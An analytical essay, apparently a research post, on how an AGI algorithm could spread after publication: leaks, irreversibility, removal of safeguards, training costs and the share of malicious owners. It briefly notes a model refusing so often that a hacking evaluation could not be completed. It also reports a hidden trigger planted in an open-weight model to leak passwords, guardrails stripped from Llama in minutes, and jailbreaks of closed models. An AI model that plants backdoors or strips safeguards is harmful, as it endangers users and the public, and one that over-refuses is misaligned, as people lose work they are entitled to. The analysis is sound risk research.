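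If a model or algorithm is leaked or stolen, the developer no longer decides when it is released. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. An algorithm would be much harder to contain than weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second, so a company that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a chance of stopping the transfer. A thirty-page description of an algorithm is about 100 kilobytes and would take less than a hundredth of a second to send. An employee also couldn't memorize a trillion weights, but could remember the idea behind an algorithm and take it to their next job.

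The last route is rediscovery, where the first developer publishes nothing and others find the algorithm anyway. The evidence on how often this happens is hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This shows that others catch up quickly, but it doesn't show how they do it. They may have found the same methods independently, read about them, hired people who knew them, or trained on the leading models' output. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported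 the claim without confirming it, and Z.ai did not respond.

Distillation copies some of what a model can do but doesn't reveal the learning procedure that produced it. A company could therefore sell access to an AGI without directly giving away the algorithm. But its competitors would learn that such an algorithm exists, and in Bostrom's toy model each leaked idea makes the remaining ones much easier to find. A customer might also use the AGI to search for an algorithm like the one that produced it, unless the company noticed and refused.

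### Why nobody can undo a release

A downloaded file works as well as the original and keeps working if the developer deletes the original. The developer usually doesn't know who has copies. A recall would have to reach every copy, because any that survives can be copied again. Suppose 1,000 people have the file and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it on request. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An algorithm is even harder to recall, because someone who has deleted the program may remember how it worked.

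Seger and colleagues observe that a developer can publish an improved version of an open model but cannot make anyone install it, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the old version. If the developer of an AGI algorithm later found a safer way to train with it, malicious owners would keep using the original method even though careful owners would switch.

Testing after a release can only inform people about something that is already public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, completed its assessment 22 days later. Testing an algorithm before release would help less than testing a model. Seger and colleagues warn that even a model that behaves safely in tests may not stay safe, because others can retrain it after release. The developer of an algorithm can test the systems it has trained itself,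 but not those that others will train on different data for different purposes.

A release can be irreversible without being dangerous. Anyone can still download GPT-2, but few people worry about it because newer systems are far more capable. Open weights generally become less dangerous as this happens and defenders acquire better tools. An algorithm may not become less dangerous, because its owners can use it to train new systems on more chips and try to improve it.

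A developer could hide a switch in what it publishes, but this would give it little control over systems that others train. People can read a short program line by line, so they could find a switch there. A switch can be hidden in weights, because nobody can read a model's behaviour off its numbers, but it has no effect on systems that others train for themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented GPU to plant a hidden trigger in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The trigger made the model hand over a project's passwords and keys, and the researchers thought almost nothing in ordinary use would have revealed it. Hidden triggers are more useful to criminals, who can pass on altered copies of somebody else's model. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies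 to check a cryptographic signature before trusting any model they download, which protects careful owners but doesn't restrict malicious ones.

### Why safeguards do not carry over

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, block requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These safeguards are part of the company's service, so they don't apply to someone who runs a model on their own hardware. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both campaign for open weights, concede in their joint guidance that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

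Other safeguards are in the weights. The developer first trains an LLM to predict text, then trains it further on answers that people approve of, including refusals of dangerous requests. This second stage changes the model's answers much more than its knowledge, so anyone who holds the weights can reverse it without losing the model's abilities. Owners sometimes reverse it by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which a small amount of apparently harmless retraining weakened a model's safety behaviour, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

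The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, tested how easily someone could deliberately remove a model's safeguards. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's report as published in The Irish Times, describes how a journalist used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. That model and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 then answered requests about chemical and biological weapons, credit card theft and the sexual abuse of children. The software's author told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. He has an interest in reporting large figures, and one person may account for many downloads. Google did not dispute the main point and called the problem a known challenge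 for all open models. The test shows that the models stopped refusing, but not whether their answers were correct or would have helped anyone do harm.

Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on a TechCrunch report. CAISI, which used different tasks, judged GLM-5.2 less harshly. It called the model's safeguards "mixed" and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, which implies that it blocked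 some. The disagreement hardly matters for someone who runs the weights at home, where, according to CAISI, people can get around an open-weight model's safeguards however robust they are.

Two weeks of extra work on GLM-5.3 did not solve the problem either. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that the model refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security company Irregular. Anthropic, a competitor, found that fairly simple methods got past the model's safeguards.

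Closed models have weak safeguards too. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreak prompts for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once, and they can see what each user is attempting.

All of this evidence concerns people who had to remove something from a finished model. The owner of an AGI algorithm can instead leave out the second stage of training. The owner also chooses the system's goal, because a program that learns from rewards, as AlphaZero did, learns to pursue whatever its owner rewards, or something close to it if alignment is imperfect. The developer could add a check to the published code that rejects certain data or goals, but a stranger could delete the check.

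A safeguard would survive only if removing it broke the algorithm. The part of a learning procedure that keeps the system harmless could in principle also be the part that makes it learn well, but nobody has shown how to build such a procedure. A removable safeguard would still be useful as a default, because careless owners would probably run the code unchanged.

### Filtering the training data

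The best reply to all this is that a developer can remove dangerous documents before training, so that the model never learns what is in them. Anyone who wants to restore that knowledge must find suitable material and train the model on it. This is harder than undoing refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model not to use it. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper argued that some methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights. OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

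*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the most thorough test of the method. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. Then they attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of that kind of material. The models still resisted substantially, and did so for more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

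That is a strong result, but the attack was small. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so the longest attack used about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, which takes nine hours on one H100 and costs a little over ten dollars. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have resisted an attacker with a thousand times the budget and enough training material. It also revealed a gap in the protection, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool.

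Another drawback of filtering, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago said in The Irish Times, is that a model never trained on dangerous material may fail to recognise when someone is using it for a malicious purpose. Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Facts about particular pathogens are in a limited number of documents, but breaking into computers draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, so a developer can't filter that out and still have a model that is useful for programming.

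Filtering the training data mostly fails when the algorithm is public, because whoever trains the system controls the filtering. The developer could publish a filtered dataset along with the code, and many owners would use it rather than collect their own. Their systems would start without the dangerous knowledge, which would help against careless owners and those who turn malicious only later. An owner who plans harm from the beginning would add the missing documents before training, and so would not have to overcome the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured. The documents might still be hard to get.

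Filtering would be a smaller obstacle for an AGI than for a present-day model. The filtered models in the experiment lacked the missing knowledge unless someone trained them on it or included it in their input. A system that can adapt as a human scientist does could read what is available, reason from general biology and plan experiments to fill the gaps. Filtering would then delay the system's owner for about as long as the system needed to study the subject.

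## From publication to thousands of running systems

Publishing the algorithm lets anyone try to become an owner, but someone has to train a system before there is anything to own. In the scenario, thousands of groups do this within weeks or months. The number of owners at a time *t* after publication is roughly

N(t) = H × s × a(t).

*H* is the number of people and organisations that have enough hardware or can pay to rent it. *s* is the fraction of them with the skill to train a system, which is larger if the developer published working code rather than only a paper. *a(t)* is the fraction of those skilled enough who have finished training a system by time *t*, which is zero until the first training run ends.

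### What training costs in late 2026

*H* depends on the price of computing power, and sources give different prices for renting the same chip, the Nvidia H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers of smaller cloud companies were paying $2.74 per chip per hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026) put the median price across 45 providers at $4.00 on 25 November, with the cheapest at $1.99. The largest cloud companies can charge far more; IntuitionLabs lists a Microsoft machine with eight H100s at about $12.29 per chip per hour.

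A GPU-month costs $2,000 to $2,900 at $2.74 to $4.00 an hour, so the round figure of a thousand dollars is too low for late 2026. The index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Then a shortage of chips pushed up other measures of the price. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. The long-run trend still favours small buyers. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in new chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

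### Three cases

The prices in the table follow from the rental market. The other figures are guesses.

| Computation for one training run | Price in late 2026 | Could pay (*H*) | Have the skill (*s*) | Owners after three months | Owners after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP (1 GPU-month) | $2,000–2,900 | 100 million | 1% | 10,000 (*a* = 1%) | 100,000 (*a* = 10%) |
| 10^24 FLOP (1,000 GPU-months) | $2.0–2.9 million | 50,000 | 20% | 200 (*a* = 2%) | 2,000 (*a* = 20%) |
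| 5×10^26 FLOP (500,000 GPU-months) | $1.0–1.4 billion | 20 | 75% | 0 | 9 (*a* = 60%) |

A hundred million people is about one in eighty of those alive, and most of them could raise $3,000 for something they badly wanted. If one in a hundred of them can get unfamiliar training code to run on a rented chip, about a million people could train an AGI.

The middle case assumes 50,000 organizations, roughly the number of companies listed on stock exchanges. Some listed companies couldn't spare $3 million, but plenty of private companies, universities, government agencies and criminal groups could. A fifth of the 50,000 might have suitable engineers or be able to hire some quickly.

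The largest case requires a billion dollars and 100,000 chips for five months. Many companies and governments have the money, but far fewer can also get the chips. Anthropic could do both. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million, less than half the price of this training run.

If all three guesses are three times too high, the estimated number of owners is 27 times too high. The first case would then have about 370 owners after three months and 3,700 after a year, and the second would have 74 after a year. The claim of thousands within months is plausible if training takes about one GPU-month and somebody publishes working code. At 1,000 GPU-months, reaching thousands of owners would probably take a year or more, and at 500,000 GPU-months it wouldn't happen through separate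 training runs.

*Foom & Doom 1* gives a figure of tens of thousands for the groups that Byrnes thinks could train a superintelligence from scratch. This corresponds to *H* × *s*, for which the table gives a million, 10,000 and 15. He estimates that the computation would take five to twenty GPU-months, which would cost between $10,000 and $58,000 at these prices, so one might have expected a larger number. He gives no calculation, and his main point is the contrast with a world in which only five giant firms matter. He may also think the skill is rarer than one in a hundred. The number of owners would be smaller than his figure until every group that could train a system had done so.

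All of this assumes that each owner trains its own system. But if one owner published its weights, other people would need only enough hardware to run them. If an AGI took 500,000 GPU-months to train but ran on a single chip, a release by any one of the nine owners in the largest case could produce as many owners as there are in the smallest case.

### How fast people copied earlier models

Meta's first Llama model was an early test of both routes. Someone posted its weights on 3 March 2023, and a week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by training the smallest version of Llama on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. A group led by researchers at Berkeley followed on 30 March with Vicuna, which cost about $300 to train. By July,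 Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the original model.

Those projects all started from Meta's weights. Repeating the training from scratch was slower, even though Meta had published a paper describing the design and the mix of data. Together and its partners released a reconstruction of the training data in April, and two Berkeley researchers finished training a copy of the smallest version in June, using about 4×10^22 FLOP, or 40 GPU-months. Many groups adapted Llama within weeks, but only a handful retrained anything like it within four months. Groups had less reason to retrain it because the original weights were already circulating.

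DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, is a closer precedent because the company published a training method along with the weights on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 partly by giving it mathematics and programming problems, checking its answers with a program, and rewarding the correct ones. Four days after the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that he and his colleagues had reproduced the effect on a small scale for less than $30, with a model that learned to check and revise its own attempts at a number puzzle. Within about a week, the head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 500 variants of R1, most of them made by adapting the weights rather than repeating the training.

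Others took a short cut and trained a model to imitate finished examples of reasoning. A group from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1-32B on 31 January. According to a table by Epoch AI, it scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored almost exactly the same the previous September. On 11 February the group released a second version, trained on reasoning generated by R1, which scored 63.6%.

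Reproducing DeepSeek's results was harder. In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that their first attempt scored 30 points on a mathematics competition where DeepSeek's version had scored 47. They thought DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. After making several changes of their own, they reached 50. Matching the published result took about two months and the resources of a very large company, whereas a small demonstration had taken four days on a student's budget.

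If the paper left out important steps, reproducing an efficient AGI algorithm would be like Pan's project in cost and ByteDance's in difficulty. Complete working code might save most of the two months. But these groups all started with models that others had already trained at great expense, so none of them had to discover how to train a language model from nothing. The first owners of a new kind of algorithm would have nothing comparable to start with.

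### Kimi K3 and the size of a model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, but says it trails the best closed models overall. Within a day of the announcement, K3 led a well-known ranking of models for programming websites (The Wire China, 2026).

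Few of the people who can download K3 can run it. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes, not counting working memory. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that running it at a useful speed would take 12 to 16 H200 chips, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen (very roughly $600,000 to $1.3 million). He considered this unrealistic for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes. Users soon posted compressed versions, but these were still far too demanding for an ordinary PC.

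Many more groups can afford to rent the chips to run K3 than to buy a million-dollar machine. Even at the H100's lower price, renting sixteen chips costs $32,000 to $46,000 a month. Someone who wants only a few answers can pay a cloud company that already runs the model, but that customer is a user rather than an owner.

Smaller models bring older capabilities to cheaper machines. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 score from December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the delay may be longer in real use. The delay is shorter when hardware isn't limited. Since January 2026, the best open models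 of any size have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop (2026)* tracks the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026 while the laptop's memory stayed the same. The score doubled every 10.7 months on average, which the article calls a doubling of intelligence, though a model with twice the score isn't clearly twice as intelligent. The rise does show that better software can add a great deal to what existing machines can do. If the first published AGI needed a server like K3's, its owners would have good reason to look for a smaller version, and people with ordinary computers might have one in a year or two.

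### What slows the spread

Bostrom observed that copying and using an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even after explaining it to everyone. He added that companies do original research partly to keep the skills they need to use other people's discoveries. This suggests that the first followers would be groups already working on similar algorithms. If the originator has already trained an AGI by the day of publication, it leads the others by at least the time a training run takes. Bostrom noted that even a short lead can be profitable, for instance by trading on financial markets before anyone else learns that a technology has become feasible.

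Data for the first stage of training are easier to get than data for the later stages. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets totaling 825 gigabytes of text. The later stages use carefully chosen examples, which companies pay for and often keep private.

A system that learns by trial and error also needs *training environments*, which are programs in which it can act and see what happens. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (Lü, 2026) reports that Moonshot released AgentEnv, software for running large numbers of these environments alongside K3. This solves the engineering problem, but an owner still has to fill the environments with tasks worth learning from. Byrnes would expect such tasks to matter less for a brain-like system, because people learn new kinds of work without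 anyone building a course for each one.

The length of a training run sets a minimum delay. More chips shorten the run if the algorithm lets them share the work efficiently, and Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks depends on this. He argues that researchers would rather spend a few months speeding up the algorithm than wait a year for each result, so they would have made it fast before it looked important. If part of the learning has to happen in sequence, extra chips won't speed up that part, and nobody could become an owner in weeks. Someone who needs three training runs to get a working system takes three times as long and pays three times as much.

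The world has enough chips for any case in the table. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) counts about 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. If each did the work of an H100, training 2,000 systems at 1,000 GPU-months apiece would use a tenth of them for one month. But other people are already using these chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that every type of chip for rent without a long contract had sold out, and that customers who had them would not give them up even at higher prices.

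Long rental contracts could exclude a group that has enough money for a single training run. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese offer from October 2026 of 128 machines at 84,000 yuan a month each. The hourly price implies eight chips per machine, or about a thousand in all, so one month's rent of roughly $1.5 million would cover the middle case. But the contract ran for five years, which brings the total to about $90 million, and far fewer than 50,000 organisations could afford that.

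News of a working AGI algorithm would make the shortage worse, since everyone would want chips at once and the companies that own data centres would have more reason to use their chips themselves than to rent them out. If training needed many chips, those companies would probably be among the first owners, and small groups would have to outbid them or wait. A shortage would do much less to stop someone who could train an AGI on a gaming card they already had.

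Electricity matters mainly at the largest scale. A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Running one for a month uses about 720 kilowatt-hours and adds about a hundred dollars to a household's bill. A thousand chips draw a megawatt, which requires a data centre. A hundred thousand draw 100 megawatts, and connecting a new site of that size to the grid can take years.

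The owner also has to pay to run the system after training. If it fits on one H100, rent is $24,000 to $35,000 a year, less than a scientist's salary in most rich countries. If it fits on a gaming card, the owner pays only for electricity. If it needs sixteen chips, as K3 may, rent is at least $380,000 a year, and some people who could afford a cheap training run couldn't afford to use the system for long.

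Worldwide computing capacity limits the number of copies more than the number of owners. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open ones. Ten thousand owners running one such agent each would use a negligible share of this capacity. If each wanted ten thousand copies, they would need 100 million, which might be more than the world could run. Existing customers are competing for the same capacity, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, three days after it announced K3, because it was short of computing power.

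### Which delays an AGI could shorten

An AGI can help the next owner train a system only after its own training is finished. The number of owners might therefore grow slowly until a few systems work, and then much faster.

Missing know-how would be the easiest delay to remove. A system with the abilities of a human scientist could read the paper, write the code that the developer left out, work out why a run had failed, collect data and build training environments. Its owner could publish the results or sell its help to others. People would then need much less skill, so *s* would rise. If it rose from 1% to 10% in the smallest case, the same level of interest would produce ten times as many owners.

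Current models already do some of this work. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's heaviest arithmetic on a chip. Lü describes one test in which K3 worked alone for up to 24 hours and reduced one kernel's running time from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. These are the company's own results on a narrow task, but faster kernels shorten training on the same hardware, and everyone who copies them benefits.

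Money and access to chips are harder to get. An AGI might earn enough to rent more chips, or break into computers and use the chips in them. Byrnes thinks the first system to steal some chips would become better at stealing others. Either way, one owner would gain computing power that somebody else had been using, and the total would stay the same.

Making more chips takes longer. K3 designed a small chip in 48 hours with freely available software, but the design was a prototype, and a factory still has to make the finished chip. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. An AGI might get more chips out of existing factories or more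 work out of each chip, but new factories take years to build. For the first months after publication, owners would have to rely on roughly the chips that already existed.

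## What share of the systems would be used maliciously

The number of owners sets how many chances there are for one of them to be malicious. With *N* owners and a malicious share *s*, the expected number of malicious systems is *N* × *s*. If every owner has the same chance *s* of being malicious, independently of the others, the chance that none of them is malicious is (1 − *s*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one is

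1 − (1 − s)^N.

The table applies both formulas to 200, 5,000 and 100,000 owners. The figure of 200 is the earlier guess for three months after publication if training takes 1,000 GPU-months, and 100,000 is the guess for a year after publication if training takes one GPU-month.

| Malicious share | 200 owners | 5,000 owners | 100,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 expected; 87% chance of at least one | 50; almost certain | 1,000; almost certain |
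| 0.1% | 0.2; 18% | 5; 99.3% | 100; almost certain |
| 0.01% | 0.02; 2% | 0.5; 39% | 10; over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0002; 0.02% | 0.005; 0.5% | 0.1; 9.5% |

Altman's remark to Levy that most humans are good is true in every row of the table. With 5,000 owners, there is a 50% chance of at least one malicious system if the malicious share is about 1 in 7,200. Nobody knows human motives well enough to say whether the true share is higher or lower.

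The formula for the chance of at least one malicious owner holds only if owners are independent, but they follow the same news, join the same movements and may imitate one another's attacks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody wants to do harm, and a 10% chance that a war or an ideology turns one owner in a thousand malicious. The average share is still 0.01%, and the expected number among 5,000 owners is still 0.5. But the chance of at least one malicious owner drops from 39% to about 10%, and if the war or ideology does have this effect, there are five malicious owners on average.

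Owners also differ in how likely they are to attack. If one fanatic among the 5,000 has a 50% chance of attacking and the others have none, the average is again 0.01%, but the chance of an attack is 50%. The share would probably also change as the algorithm spread. The first owners would mostly be people already working on similar algorithms. Later owners would be more like the general public, and a few might rent chips solely to do harm.

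Counting owners also ignores how much computing power each one has. If 4,999 owners run one chip each and a hostile state runs 100,000, the state is 0.02% of the owners but has 95% of the computing power. If instead 50 of the 5,000 owners are malicious and have one chip each, while 100 honest companies have 10,000 chips each, the malicious share is 1% of owners but only about 0.005% of computing power. For an attack that one small system can carry out, the number of malicious owners matters more. In a long contest between attackers and defenders, the share of computing power may matter more, because extra chips let an owner run more copies at once.

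### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom argued that the share could not be zero in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He thought people vary so much that some fraction of them will choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. He used the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. They might act out of ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or curiosity, or as part of an extortion plot.

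In Bostrom's main thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to use one, but Bostrom expected that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. In another version, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. One such team would be enough to destroy civilisation, and Bostrom thought some group would probably do so within a few years.

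He considered it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred, but gave no survey or crime statistics to support this figure. At one in a million, the residual would include more than 8,000 people worldwide, and the chance of finding one of them among 5,000 randomly chosen owners would be only 0.5%. Owners choose themselves, however, and someone who wants to destroy civilisation has an unusually strong reason to download the algorithm. If such people were ten times as common among owners as in the population, the chance would be about 5%. The malicious share is also larger than the residual, because it includes extortionists, spies and armies that want to do serious harm and survive it.

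Bostrom estimated that halving the residual, the number of would-be attackers, would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and he treated each order of magnitude of the number needed as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), which is 7.5% of a range of four orders of magnitude.

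With only a few thousand owners, halving the share could help much more. At a share of 0.01%, it would reduce the chance of a malicious owner among 5,000 from 39% to 22%. At 1%, it would halve the number of attackers but not noticeably change that chance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Bostrom with a proposal to shrink the residual by deradicalising people, which by this arithmetic would help more while there are few owners. Bostrom himself made an exception for the first years of a technology that only specialists can use, when laboratories could screen the people they hire. Publishing working code would shorten that period.

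### How long until somebody does it

The formula gives each owner one chance to be malicious, but people could keep their systems for years and turn malicious later. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, took time into account. John Sotos, a physician, was trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, and suggested that biotechnology may destroy them. In his model, *E* people or organisations are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

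C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*), so multiplying the number of owners by ten divides the median by ten. If *P* is one in a million, the median is 140 years with 5,000 owners and seven years with 100,000. The chance that civilisation has ended reaches 5% after about ten years in the first case and six months in the second.

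To estimate *E* for biotechnology, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers, though some authors publish under more than one name. If that many people could end civilisation, and each had about a 1 in 26 million chance of doing so each year, the median survival time would be a century.

The model is pessimistic in assuming that the first attempt always succeeds and always ends civilisation. It also assumes that *E* and *P* stay constant. The most dangerous owners would tend to act early, leaving less dangerous ones on average. Better defences would also reduce *E*, as Sotos recognised, but growth in the number of owners would increase it. He calculated that a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190 if *E* grew by 1% a year, whereas the number of AGI owners could grow tenfold in nine months.

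### What researchers have measured

Neither Bostrom nor Sotos measured how many people would misuse a powerful technology. The closest thing to a measurement comes from people who already run or modify AI models on their own machines.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which maps the internet, spent 293 days looking for publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted the machines whose standing instructions to the model used a common "uncensored" template. Carrier Management (2026) reported a broader count from the same research, covering any instructions that could enable harm.

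Other researchers counted altered models. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models without proper safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also covers applications that people built with such models and posted on GitHub. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied versions of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux that users had retrained to depict real people. About 96% of these depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented.

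| Source | What the researchers counted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 201 machines using the "uncensored" template | 175,108 exposed machines | 0.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models without proper safeguards | More than 700,000 models on Hugging Face | 1.7% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 810 versions of Stable Diffusion depicting real people | 10,991 versions | 7.3% |
| Carrier Management | Models with instructions that could enable harm | Models with visible instructions | 7.5% |
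| 10a Labs | 411 explicitly malicious applications | 1,643 applications using models without safeguards | 25% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 1,271 versions of Flux depicting real people | 4,358 versions | 29% |

The highest share is about 250 times the lowest, mostly because the estimates count different things. Even 0.1% and 7.5% come from the same research. The 0.1% is a minimum because it includes only one kind of template. The 7.5% applies to the roughly one-quarter of models whose instructions the researchers could see. If the rest were harmless, the share would be 1.9% of all the models they observed. Instructions that could enable harm also don't prove that anyone did harm.

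A missing safeguard is also weak evidence of malice. The models in Lin and colleagues' count include Mistral-7B-v0.1, which never had a moderation mechanism. Users have downloaded it more than 19 million times, and most of them probably wanted a free model to build on. The 25% in the 10a Labs study comes from people who had already chosen a model that wouldn't refuse, so it is weak evidence about owners in general. Even in that study, 10a Labs classed the remaining 75% of applications as ambiguous, and the largest group of applications was ordinary chatbots without safeguards.

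The deepfake figures are closer to a rate of actual misuse, and they vary widely with the circumstances. Models depicting real people made up 11% of the Stable Diffusion versions on Civitai but only 0.3% of those on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent, whereas Civitai's rules left a loophole. Flux came out in August 2024, and a user could adapt it with as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer machine. By December, 44% of the new add-ons for Flux on Civitai depicted real people. The share of misuse can therefore reach nearly half when a harmful use is easy, popular and unlikely to be punished.

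The number of models can also be a poor guide to how many people are responsible for them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. One user had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times. Similarly, 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies of language models without safeguards, which other people could run on ordinary computers. A few people can supply many others, so the share of owners who are malicious may be much smaller than the share of users who do harm.

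### What companies can see

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. The companies that run these models can watch for misuse, and the paper cites three of their reports from 2026. Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with a previously unknown software flaw, which they had probably used AI to exploit. Anthropic reported growing use of models to write malware and steal passwords and data. OpenAI disrupted a network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

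Most documented cases may involve closed models because criminals prefer them, as they are more capable and easier to use. But it could also be because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Suppose criminals used open and closed models equally often, and investigators detected half the cases on closed models but only 1% of those on open ones. Then 98% of the documented cases would involve closed models. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, SentinelLABS's parent company, compared the unmonitored use of open models to an iceberg, according to Carrier Management. SentinelLABS could only scan machines that were accessible from the internet, and a competent criminal would have blocked outside access to theirs.

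Dividing the number of reported cases by the number of customers would not give the malicious share either. One case may involve a whole network with many accounts, and some criminals stop using a service when it blocks them. The evidence of intent can also be weak. Anthropic found only that some uses of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, and some legitimate research could do the same.

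### Attempts at biological attack

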